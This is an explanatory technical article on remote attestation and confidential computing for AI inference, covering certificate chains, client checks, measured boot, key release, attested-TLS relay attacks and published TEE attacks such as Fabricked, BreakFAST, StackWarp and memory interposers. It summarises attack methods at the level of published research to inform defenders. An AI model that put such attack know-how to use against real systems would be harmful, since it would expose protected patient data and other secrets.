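This server's attestation key is new to the client, so the client needs a reason to trust the signature. It starts from Intel's root certificate, which it already holds. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder.

Intel's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which signs a certificate for a key unique to this processor. The processor's key certifies the attestation key, which signs the report. The client verifies each signature with the public key one level up. If all are valid, the report was signed with a key that Intel recognises as belonging to one of its processors.

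The client must use its own copy of the root certificate. Otherwise an attacker could create a root key and send a complete false chain based on it. NVIDIA's chain for the H100 has five certificates, and the driver supplies the root along with two others. Gu and colleagues observed that the verifier replaces this root with a local copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.

AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key that signs reports. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the security processor derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of four pieces of firmware. An update that changes the reported versions therefore gives the chip a new signing key. To get the matching certificate, the client sends AMD's server the chip's identifier and firmware versions, as AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance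 with AMD SEV-SNP* explains. AMD writes the versions into the certificate, so the client does not have to rely on what the firmware reports about itself.

### What the client must check

The client should release the key only if all seven of these conditions hold, where ∧ means "and":

*Accept* = *G* ∧ *U* ∧ *V* ∧ *D* ∧ *M* ∧ *N* ∧ *K*

| | Condition | What an attacker gains if the client skips it |
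|---|---|---|
| *G* | Genuine: every signature is valid, up to the manufacturer's root key | They can make up a report on a machine that has no TEE |
| *U* | Unrevoked: the manufacturer has not withdrawn any certificate in the chain | They can keep forging reports with a stolen attestation key after the manufacturer has withdrawn its certificate |
| *V* | Version: the firmware is recent enough | They can run old firmware and exploit a known flaw in it |
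| *D* | Debugging is off | They can use the host's debugging access to read the protected memory |
| *M* | Measurement: the code matches the reference values | They can run their own program in a genuine TEE and have it send the records out |
| *N* | Nonce: the report contains the number the client just sent | They can reuse an old report from a TEE they once broke into |
| *K* | Key: the connection's certificate matches the hash in the report | They can pass on a genuine report from another TEE and receive the decryption key themselves |

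Suppose the hospital sends the nonce 4821 and requires firmware version 8 or later. A report comes back with valid signatures, the right nonce and the right measurement, but firmware version 7. The client must refuse it even though the other six conditions appear to hold, because a flaw in version 7 may have let an attacker falsify the rest of the report.

ANSSI stresses that without the code measurement, a report from a genuine chip shows only that a TEE exists somewhere, not that it is running the hospital's software. The agency also calls checking versions and security options tedious and error-prone, and points users to existing software libraries.

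The revocation check requires current information, so in the Intel exchange the client downloads revocation lists from Intel's certification service. A client that accepts the report when it cannot get a current list has in effect skipped the check. An attacker who can block the client's network traffic can cause this.

Large companies can get these checks wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a WhatsApp feature that summarises private messages inside TEEs. The auditors found 28 problems before launch, eight of them high-severity. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, has since fixed the attestation faults described here.

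One fault concerned condition *N*. The server's report contained no random number from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have copied its report and connection keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Phones that connected to that server would have accepted it as genuine and sent it their messages. Meta now includes in each report the random number that the phone sends when it opens a connection.

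Another fault concerned condition *V*. The phone checked the firmware version, but read it from the report instead of from AMD's certificate. An attacker in control of old firmware could have written a newer version number into the report, but could not have forged the certificate, which the phone now checks.

A cautious client can add an eighth condition, that the chip is on a list of known machines. Birkholz and colleagues note that this narrows the client's trust from everything a manufacturer has made to particular devices, such as those in a physically secure building. WhatsApp had no such list at first. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that an attacker could therefore have used any SEV-SNP processor compromised elsewhere. Trail of Bits says that Meta has since published the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs.

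A correct nonce shows that the attester signed the report after receiving the request, but not when the measurements were taken. A launch measurement is taken when the virtual machine starts, which may be weeks before the request, and it leaves out code loaded since.

The client can hand most of this work to a verifier service. CENSUS tested one from Intel, which takes a report and returns a signed verdict. CENSUS advises the client to compare the values in the verdict with those in the original report, because otherwise the client is trusting the service instead of the hardware. During the tests, CENSUS found a bug, which it judged non-malicious and reported to Intel. It cites the bug as evidence that the risk is real.

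### Adding the GPU

The processor's report cannot show whether the GPU is genuine or in confidential mode. For AI inference, a verifier must therefore check a second report, which the GPU signs with a key that traces back to NVIDIA's root key.

Gu and colleagues traced this check on an H100. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine collects the certificates and uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any have been revoked. It then obtains the GPU's report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads signed reference values from NVIDIA for the driver and firmware versions in use and compares them with the records. The report's signing key also depends on the firmware, because the GPU derives the key from a built-in secret and the firmware's measurements.

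The GPU's report does not cover the driver, which runs on the processor and sets up the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with that channel while the GPU's report remained valid. The processor-side measurements must therefore include the driver.

Existing systems divide the checking in different ways. In Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks the processor's report and looks up the measurements in a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report at startup and shuts down if the check fails. The phone does not need the GPU's report, because the measurement shows that the virtual machine is running code that performs the check.

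This arrangement works only if the measured code performs the check. According to heise online, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system at first had no security checks on its GPUs. A phone could have verified the processor's report and still sent messages to a system with an unchecked GPU.

Alternatively, one outside service can check both reports. In the ENCLAVEX system of Schambach and colleagues, a key-release service receives the processor's and GPU's reports before it provides any secrets. *C8s* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a combined report includes the GPU's evidence. An outside service can tighten its rules for GPUs without changing the virtual machine. Meta, by contrast, writes the permitted GPU firmware versions into the validation code, so changing them requires releasing new code.

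CENSUS combined the two approaches. Its virtual machine obtained a signed verdict on the GPU from NVIDIA's remote service and sent it to the client over the connection whose certificate the client had already matched to the processor's report. The client therefore knew that the verdict came from the virtual machine it had just checked. But the virtual machine itself chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client still relied on the measured code to obtain a fresh report.

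### Measured boot and the virtual TPM

A confidential virtual machine loads its software in stages, and the processor measures only the first. The host copies an initial image into memory, and the processor hashes it to produce the launch measurement. On TDX, this image is typically the firmware that starts the virtual machine. The operating system and the program that runs the model load later, so the launch measurement does not cover them.

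Measured boot extends the record to these later stages by having each one hash the next before running it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel can hash the application. The hashes go into a register that software can add to but not overwrite. Each addition replaces the old value *R* with

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *m* is the hash of the next stage, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If the register starts at 0, and the boot loader and kernel have hashes *a* and *b*, it ends at *H*(*H*(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). A malicious kernel cannot remove its own hash, because the boot loader recorded it before the kernel started. The kernel can add entries, but it cannot find one that would return the register to the value for an honest kernel. The verifier repeats the calculation with the expected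 hashes and compares the results.

TDX has four of these registers and includes them in the signed report. CENSUS tested whether a customer could predict their values. It built an image from Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, calculated the expected value of one register, and found an exact match on the running machine. It did not calculate the value of another register, which is harder to predict. Google's tool could reproduce the launch measurement, but Google does not publish the firmware's source code. The customer can therefore confirm which firmware started the machine but cannot inspect what it does.

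Cloud providers often record the later stages in a virtual TPM. A TPM, or trusted platform module, is a security chip that stores boot measurements on an ordinary computer, and a virtual TPM is a program that imitates one. ANSSI found that some providers run this program outside the confidential virtual machine, next to the hypervisor. A hostile host could then make it report false measurements, so publishing its source code would not make it trustworthy. ANSSI wants providers to run the virtual TPM inside the TEE and have the processor measure it. The client could then check the virtual TPM first and use its records to check everything that loaded afterwards.

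ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that no current cloud service let customers attest every boot stage of a confidential virtual machine. The obstacles were the firmware that providers insert, a virtual TPM whose code was not open to review, and checks that usually stopped at the kernel and so did not cover the program that handles the data. Customers could build a complete chain on servers they controlled, but this took expert engineering.

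### Releasing the key

The virtual machine's starting image is unencrypted, so the hospital's decryption key has to arrive after attestation. A person at the hospital cannot approve every restart, so larger services use a key-release service that stores the keys, checks the reports and applies the owner's rules automatically.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a developer who licenses a model to a customer. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted files. The key-release service sends the key only to a TEE running a particular version of the developer's serving program with particular settings. If the customer changes the program so that it copies the weights out, the service does not send the key.

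The measurement has to be specific enough to support such a rule. Confidential AI uses Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many machines, and one of its confidential virtual machines can run several programs. These programs share the same launch measurement, so a rule based only on that measurement would let any of them request another's key. The company had to add a way to identify each program. Schambach and colleagues were concerned that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside the virtual machine, so their system measures the application separately and gives the keys only to that application.

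The key-release service should be separate from the host. If the cloud provider runs both, an administrator who cannot read the TEE's memory may be able to take the decryption key from the key service and decrypt the stored files, so the customer still has to trust the provider. ANSSI notes that "bring your own key" offers, in which the customer supplies the key but the provider's service uses it, do not solve this problem.

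ANSSI's alternatives are an independent key service that supports attestation, or one that the customer runs. An independent operator could also misuse the keys, so Schambach and colleagues put their service in its own TEE. The user attests the service before giving it rules and secrets.

Separation makes the system less reliable. ANSSI warns that the whole system stops if the cloud provider, the key service or the link between them fails. Suppose the provider and the key service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Both are available at once 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so the expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 18, even with a perfect link. While the key service is down, a virtual machine that already has its key may keep running, but one that restarts cannot unlock its data. Large services start and stop machines all the time.

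A customer can avoid this dependence by having the virtual machine create its own disk key and seal it with the virtual TPM, which releases the key only if the boot measurements are unchanged. CENSUS points out that the machine can then restart without contacting anyone, but the owner can no longer cut off its access to the key. An outside key service could refuse the next request for the key if an attacker took over the machine.

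## What a valid attestation does not prove

A report that passes all seven checks shows that a genuine, up-to-date chip signed a set of hashes in answer to the client's request. It does not by itself prove that the hashes cover all the code in the machine, that the hospital's records will go to the machine that produced the report, that this machine is in a known country, or that the code will handle the records properly.

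### How much of the code the report covers

Suppose the AI company rents a confidential virtual machine with SEV-SNP from AWS, and the hospital finds the expected launch measurement in the report. AWS publishes the source code of the firmware that starts the machine, so the hospital can compile it and confirm the hash. But the measurement covers only that firmware, so it would be the same if someone had altered the operating system to copy every patient record to an outside server.

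*A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examined five services from AWS, Microsoft and Google. None let a customer verify the whole trusted computing base, and all required trust in the cloud provider as well as the chip maker. On AWS, a closed-source tool modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer cannot export the result. The hospital therefore couldn't calculate the correct hash even if the processor did measure the operating system. AWS customers can use secure boot to restrict which software may start, but changing that setting did not change the measurement.

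The first three rows of the table come from Sardar's comparison in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (2025). The last row comes from Eisoldt and colleagues.

| Confidential virtual machines | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can read the firmware's source and rebuild it | Yes | No | No |
| The virtual TPM runs inside the TEE | No | Yes | No |
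| Customers can fetch the processor's report directly | Yes | No | Yes |
| The processor's report covers later boot stages | No | No | With TDX only |

Azure puts the virtual TPM in the right place, but customers cannot inspect it. A layer of Microsoft software inside the TEE requests the processor's report once, at startup, and stores it in the virtual TPM. Customers can't add a nonce, so the processor's report fails condition *N*. The virtual TPM can sign fresh statements with a key that the stored report identifies by its hash, but customers who rely on those statements depend on closed-source Microsoft code. Microsoft also offers a verifier service that runs in an SGX enclave, but customers can compare that enclave's measurement only with a value that Microsoft supplies.

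Azure's container service comes closer to covering the application. The customer writes a policy listing the permitted programs and commands, and the processor's report includes a hash of that policy. But the Microsoft agent that enforces the policy is closed-source too.

On Google's TDX machines, the runtime registers hold measurements of the operating system, but Google's closed-source firmware writes the early entries, so a customer who relies on the registers must also trust Google.

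The main gaps seem to have persisted into 2026. For *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, Suzaki (2026) ran attestation on the three large clouds and on Sakura, a Japanese provider. Azure still supplied its evidence through the virtual TPM. All four runtime registers contained zeros on its TDX machines, which were only in preview when Eisoldt and colleagues did their study. Sakura appears to run its virtual TPM in a more privileged layer of the confidential virtual machine, where the processor's report covers it. Microsoft has developed OpenHCL, an open-source version of its inner layer, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that Azure was not yet using it. Suzaki did not examine whether providers had opened their firmware, so the tests do not show whether Azure uses OpenHCL now.

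A known method extends the launch measurement to the kernel, its startup files and its settings. The hypervisor puts hashes of these items into a table inside the firmware image. The launch measurement covers this table, and the firmware checks each item against it before using the item. This requires modified firmware, which the large clouds did not let customers install. ANSSI warns that even then the host can add unmeasured memory pages after startup, so the measured code must itself check whatever it loads.

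How much these gaps matter depends on whom the customer fears. Eisoldt and colleagues note that companies pooling data for drug research may worry mainly about one another and regard the cloud provider as neutral. A German hospital has less freedom to trust the provider, because the certification body gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records and wants the infrastructure provider technically excluded. None of the five services achieved that exclusion.

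### Whether the client has reached the attested machine

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a secret. The server then sends a certificate and signs the handshake with the matching private key. An ordinary certificate ties that key to a name, such as the AI company's web address. Attested TLS is a family of protocols that add attestation evidence to the connection.

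*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. The client therefore learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is. In a diversion attack, an attacker on the network redirects the hospital's connection to another TEE that runs the same software. If that TEE has not been compromised, the records still reach the right program. But an attacker who has extracted the attestation key from a single machine can redirect connections to that machine and read the data, so one compromised TEE endangers every client that uses such a protocol.

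In a relay attack, the evidence comes from the machine the hospital wanted, but the connection ends elsewhere:

1. The hospital's computer starts a connection and sends a nonce. An attacker who controls the host's network intercepts it.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine confidential virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine creates a key pair and obtains a signed report that contains a hash of the nonce and its public key.
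4. The attacker passes the report and certificate to the hospital but runs their own Diffie–Hellman exchange with it. They sign the handshake with the virtual machine's private key, which they have stolen.
5. The hospital finds that all seven conditions hold, and sends the records to the attacker.

The exchange in the previous section has the same weakness. Its report covers the nonce and the certificate, but not the secret that protects the connection, so condition *K* holds only if one private key stays secret.

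Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, expresses the missing property as a formula. For any piece of evidence *e* and any secrets *x* and *y*,

*Client*(*e*, *x*) ∧ *Server*(*e*, *y*) → *x* = *y*

If a client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and a server issued *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* must equal *y*. Suppose the hospital shares the secret 17 with the attacker, and the attacker shares the secret 52 with the genuine machine. The same evidence appears on both connections, but 17 ≠ 52, so the property fails. If the signed report had included a hash of 52, the hospital would have compared it with a hash of its own secret, 17, found a mismatch and closed the connection.

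The property has three levels of strength, depending on which secret the evidence matches. That secret is the Diffie–Hellman secret at level 1, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages at level 2, and the key that encrypts the client's actual data at level 3. Each level implies the ones below it.

Sardar and two co-authors used ProVerif to test seven ways of tying evidence to the connection during the handshake, including the client's nonce, the server's public key and several combinations. ProVerif takes a mathematical description of a protocol and searches for a sequence of steps by which an attacker could violate a stated property. It found a relay attack on all seven, and none of the attacks depends on weak cryptography. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who develop one of the affected products, write in *TLS and TEEs* that none of the seven reaches even level 1.

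Cocos AI is a platform on which several parties can run computations on confidential data. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors, and listed no patch when it appeared in March 2026. The same weakness affected Contrast from Edgeless Systems, several Privasys programs, a sample implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

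After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta added a random number, or nonce, to its reports. This does not stop a relay, because the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and get a fresh report. With a nonce alone, the attacker doesn't even need a stolen key. A later Meta specification adds the server's public key, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, still judged Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable in September 2026. By then the Consortium had archived its sample, and Privasys had begun moving to another design.

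Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but reply that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. This is a fair point, because an attacker who can read that key from protected memory can often read the patient records there too, and so has little need for a relay. The attack matters most when the key leaks in another way, for example because an operator supplied it from outside the TEE or the virtual machine generated it from poor random numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though they do not claim that it exposed any particular product. Ordinary coding errors can also remove the protection. In August 2026 the makers of Cocos AI disclosed that their software for AMD machines could accept a report whose field for the nonce and key was empty.

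The people who found CVE-2026-33697 call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the vulnerability's severity score, 7.5 out of 10, is higher than those of several hardware attacks. The comparison is weaker than it looks because two of the attacks on their list have no score. Both are physical attacks, which puts them outside the chip makers' threat models.

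Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that a protocol construction failed, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the technical point is right because the chips isolated the code and signed true reports. This would not help a hospital that sent its records to an attacker, since it needs the whole chain to work.

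Anjuna's alternative attests each TEE, gives it a shared secret, and then uses that secret to open the connection. A relay without the secret cannot complete the connection. However, an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass attestation and collect the secret, and the protection also depends on the secret staying inside the TEE afterwards. Van Lare's claim that this method makes diversion impossible therefore goes too far.

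The researchers who found the relay attack recommend attesting after the handshake instead. Both ends can then derive a value from the finished connection's keys, and the TEE includes it in the signed report. A relay fails because the attacker's two connections give different values. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, knew of no attacks on this method, but a formal proof was still in progress. The application must also hold back its data until the check succeeds, because the connection can carry data before then.

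*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a gate on the client that lets the client's opening message through and queues everything after it until the server proves that its half of this connection's Diffie–Hellman exchange came from protected code. If the proof fails, the gate discards the queue. Neither the TLS software nor the service has to change. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) instead propose protecting the private key in a more privileged layer of the virtual machine. That makes the key harder to steal but leaves the evidence tied to the key rather than to the connection.

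### Where the machine is

A valid attestation report does not prove where the server is. Suppose a German hospital's contract requires patient records to stay in Germany, and the hospital's client software receives a valid report from an AMD processor. The same server would produce an equally valid report in Frankfurt or Singapore.

The report includes the chip's identifier, which would help if the hospital knew where that chip was. Sardar's comparison of the three clouds concludes that only the cloud provider can supply that information. AWS's SEV-SNP machines reveal even less about the chip, because they sign reports with a type of key that AMD ties to the cloud provider so that the provider can move workloads between its machines. The report then identifies AWS, which helps guard against an impostor running its own server, but it doesn't show which of the many countries with AWS data centres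 the machine is in.

A diversion attack makes this worse because the hospital's connection goes somewhere else, even though the provider may be telling the truth about its own machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. That approach is reasonable for protecting secrecy, but it does not satisfy a residency rule, which the AI company would break by processing records abroad even if nobody read them.

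A spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty", in a statement that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reproduce. For now, a promise about location depends on the provider's contract and on audits of its buildings.

### What the measured code does

Suppose now that the report covers every program in the machine, the connection is sound and the server is in Frankfurt. However, the AI company's engineers forgot to remove a debugging feature that logs each prompt and sends the log to an outside monitoring service. The program's hash still matches the reference value, because the reference value is the hash of a program with that feature. The attestation is therefore valid even though the prompts leave the TEE.

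A hash identifies a program but does not show what it does or whether it is secure. ANSSI points out that confidential computing does not protect an application against weak passwords or against database commands that users enter through a form. It can even make code vulnerable that was safe elsewhere. An ordinary operating system trusts its hardware, so its drivers are not written to handle malicious data from a disk or network card. In a confidential virtual machine, a hostile host may imitate those devices, so the operating system has to treat all data from them as a possible attack.

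Software that enforces the rules can have faults too. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, whose generated policies failed to detect some substituted program images. A client could find the expected policy in the report while an unexpected program ran.

The gap between identity and behaviour is even wider for a language model. If the measurements cover the weights, the hospital can confirm that the server runs the model it tested last month, but not whether that model will leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues similarly argue that evidence about the technical state of an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, does not show whether the agent's permissions fit the task, who is responsible for its actions, or whether anyone can still intervene.

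Someone has to examine code to judge what it does. If the AI company publishes its source code, the hospital or an auditor can look for the forgotten logging feature. But the processor measures the compiled program, not the source, and the company could publish clean source code while running a different program.

A reproducible build lets an auditor check whether the measurement in an attestation report matches published source code. The developer holds constant everything that affects compilation, such as compiler versions, file order and timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. The auditor compiles the published version, hashes the result and compares the hash with the measurement. Otherwise, a single different timestamp would change the hash, and the auditor could not tell a harmless difference from a back door. ANSSI asks cloud providers for open-source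 firmware, and for reproducible builds at least wherever customers cannot supply their own components.

An audit's reliability still depends on the auditors and their methods. Cocos AI's code was public, and its developers completely redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the relay weakness remained. Trail of Bits missed the relay attack when it reviewed WhatsApp's system, and Sardar notes that the review did not use formal methods. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues nevertheless expect closed-source products to be more vulnerable, because outside researchers cannot easily check them.

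Even if a program has been well audited, a valid attestation does not prove that every customer gets the same one. The AI company could publish an honest version and secretly run a different one for a single hospital, with a reference value that matches the different version. A public release log makes this harder. The company must enter the hash of each release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite, and clients refuse any server whose measurement is missing from it. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for its devices. Unmitigated Risk reports that Apple logs every production build and that users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Phones running WhatsApp make a similar check against the log that Cloudflare keeps.

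A special version for one hospital would then have to appear in the public log, where researchers could ask what it was for. But releases are not checked for harm before they are logged, and a client will accept a harmful one as readily as a good one. Outsiders see only an unexplained hash if the source code is secret. If the code is public, they may find the harmful change, but perhaps only after the server has processed the hospital's records.

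## How the protection has been broken

Everything described so far depends on the chip working as its maker says, and often it has not. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that attacks had regularly circumvented the protections since their introduction ten years earlier. Researchers have published several more attacks since then, some of which produce a false attestation report that passes all seven of the client's checks.

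The access an attack requires determines who could carry it out. If control of the host's software is enough, the attacker could be a rogue administrator or a remote intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. An attack with an interposer requires physical access to the server.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips that exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules on this network send each request either to memory or to a device, such as a network card. The motherboard's firmware sets the device rules when the server starts. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP has to remain secure even if a hostile cloud provider wrote it.

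Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich showed in *FABRICKED* that it did not. The firmware should ask AMD's security processor to lock the routing rules before the operating system starts. The researchers altered the firmware to skip this request, and the security processor never checked whether the lock was on. They also found that the network checked the security processor's requests against the device rules first, even when those requests were meant for memory. This let them divert the processor's writes while it was setting up the reverse map table, which records who owns each page. The writes were lost, the setup finished without an error, and the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there.

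For each confidential virtual machine, the security processor keeps an encrypted record with the launch measurement and a setting that allows or forbids debugging. Only the reverse map table stops the hypervisor from overwriting this record. With the table under their control, the researchers demonstrated two attacks:

- **Forged attestation.** They started an altered virtual machine and replaced its stored measurement with one from an honest machine. The security processor then signed a report with the honest measurement. This worked every time.
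- **Debugging after the check.** They turned on debugging in a machine that had already passed attestation, which let the hypervisor have any of its memory decrypted. They could not choose the new value of the encrypted setting, only scramble it and see what came out. Each try has a one-in-two chance, so an attacker should need two on average. Over 1,006 runs they needed 1.97, and the attack took 1.59 milliseconds.

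Even if the hospital's client correctly confirms that debugging is off, debugging may be on two milliseconds later. The virtual machine cannot detect the change.

The firmware version check still helps, because the forged report shows the real version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest version that contains the fix for most of the affected server processors, for example 5 for the EPYC 9005 series. A client that requires at least this version will refuse an unpatched machine. AMD describes the flaw as affecting some products based on its Zen 5 processor design, but it also lists fixes for the older Zen 3 and Zen 4. The researchers had only a Zen 5 machine to test.

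*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrated an attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5 that requires less control, because it works from the hypervisor without altered motherboard firmware. The hypervisor can have the security processor copy data, and it can set the addresses at which some of the chip's internal components appear. The researchers placed a component at the address where the security processor was about to write, so the write changed the chip's own settings instead of memory. This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more powerful program into using its privileges for them.

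Giersfeld and colleagues used these writes to switch off the ownership checks on devices. An ordinary graphics card controlled by the hypervisor could then read and write protected memory. They turned on debugging 100,000 times without a failure, which took 3.2 milliseconds on average and about 25 at worst. Forging the measurement also worked every time.

AMD accepted that this attack falls within SEV-SNP's threat model and sent fixes to server makers in November and December 2025. Customers have had trouble confirming that a given server has the fixes. AMD (2026) revised its notice on 24 September to remove the version numbers that a client could look for in an attestation report, and gave no reason in its revision note.

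Giersfeld and colleagues argued that the two attacks belong to a wider class, in which a hostile host corrupts the network inside the processor. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a further case, a software-only attack that redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The setup checks pass even though the memory protections were never put in place. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge valid reports.

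### Moving the stack pointer

StackWarp exploits a different part of the processor, the mechanism that tracks the stack pointer. A program keeps temporary values, and the addresses it must return to, in an area of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer marks its current place there. On AMD processors that run two threads on each core, the threads share an undocumented setting that affects how the core tracks this pointer.

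Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found that a hypervisor running on one thread can flip this setting while a confidential virtual machine runs on the other. This shifts the virtual machine's stack pointer by a distance the attacker chooses, up to 640 bytes in their tests. The program then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place, without the attacker having to decrypt anything.

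The team, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, used these shifts to recover a private signing key from one faulty signature, log in through OpenSSH without the password, gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and run their own code in its kernel. A launch measurement would reveal none of this, because the processor takes the measurement before the attack begins.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the underlying fault on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. They say they demonstrated the attacks on fully patched Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, although the only Zen 5 chip in their table of tested models is a desktop chip that cannot run confidential virtual machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists Zen 5 server processors among those that need the fix, so this gap in the testing matters little. Operators can also block the attack by running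 only one thread per core, which somewhat reduces capacity.

| | Fabricked | BreakFAST | StackWarp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker must control | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Hypervisor | Hypervisor, with two threads per core |
| Server processors AMD has fixed | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| Success in tests | 100% for forged reports | 100% | Repeatable shifts of a chosen size |
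| Forged attestation | Yes | Yes | Not demonstrated |
| AMD's severity score, out of 10 | 5.9 | 8.5 and 5.9 (two flaws) | 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the scale |
| First fixes for server makers | November 2025 | November 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Public announcement | April 2026 | May 2026 | January 2026 |

Researchers normally tell those who can install a fix before they tell the public. This is awkward in confidential computing because, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, the cloud providers who must install the fix may themselves be the attackers, and their customers, the potential victims, hear later. The last two rows show that the public announcement of these three attacks came roughly four to six months after the fixes. During that time, a hospital had no reason to raise the minimum version its client accepted.

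All three attacks target AMD processors, but this is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel, but gave up because Intel's method of checking the internal network is proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published much of its firmware's source code, which gave them a starting point. They cite a Google Project Zero review that looked for ways to attack TDX through hostile motherboard firmware and found none, though the reviewers complained of missing specifications and source code. Neither ETH Zurich team had a processor with Arm's CCA available to test.

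### Leaks through side channels

The host can also learn secrets without changing anything, by watching how a protected machine uses shared hardware. ANSSI lists several methods, including interrupting a program after every instruction, reading performance counters and tracking which memory pages the program accesses. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks on AI workloads, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that recovered neural networks' weights and users' inputs from repeating ciphertexts.

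Experts differ on how well customers can defend themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that software inside the virtual machine can counter the known cache and ciphertext attacks. ANSSI says that in some cases software cannot fully remove the risk and the hardware has to change. Even where software is enough, someone has to rewrite it so that its timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. An AI company that chose a confidential virtual machine because its existing model server would run there unchanged has probably not done this.

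*SKYFALL*, a paper due to appear at a 2027 security conference, describes a more direct leak on AMD processors. To save time, the cache predicts where a value is stored from a short hash of its address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker who controls the host can pick an address whose hash matches that of a protected one and recover data left in the cache. The researchers extracted the state of an SEV-SNP machine this way. AMD's existing defences against related attacks had gaps.

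### Attacks with a device on the memory wiring

The physical attacks exploit the weaknesses of memory encryption described earlier. With a passive interposer, the attacker records memory traffic and looks for repeated ciphertexts. An active interposer also lets the attacker interfere with the traffic and exploit the lack of freshness.

WireTap (2025) is a passive attack. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the attacker gets an SGX machine to encrypt known values and records the resulting ciphertexts, building a dictionary for decoding other data. The researchers used it to recover the attestation key held by Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs reports. Their equipment cost about $1,000.

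Battering RAM (2025) is an active attack and much cheaper. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device, and KU Leuven put its cost below 50 euros. In 2024 the same Leuven team published BadRAM, which made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, and Intel and AMD responded with fixes. The new device gets past those fixes by behaving normally until someone flips a switch. It then redirects requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, The Hacker News (2025) reported. This let the team read and write unencrypted enclave data on Intel's SGX and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

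Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, and at first the only Intel processors affected were third-generation Xeons. TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced in October 2025, extended the passive method to DDR5 and so to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the parts cost under $1,000 and that the team extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. AMD's option to hide ciphertext did not help, because it hides the ciphertext only from the host's software, not from someone tapping the wires.

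Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, but notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system kernel, which lets them place the data they want on the one memory module they are watching. A cloud provider could do this, as could an employee with both administrator rights and a key to the server room, but someone with only physical access could not.

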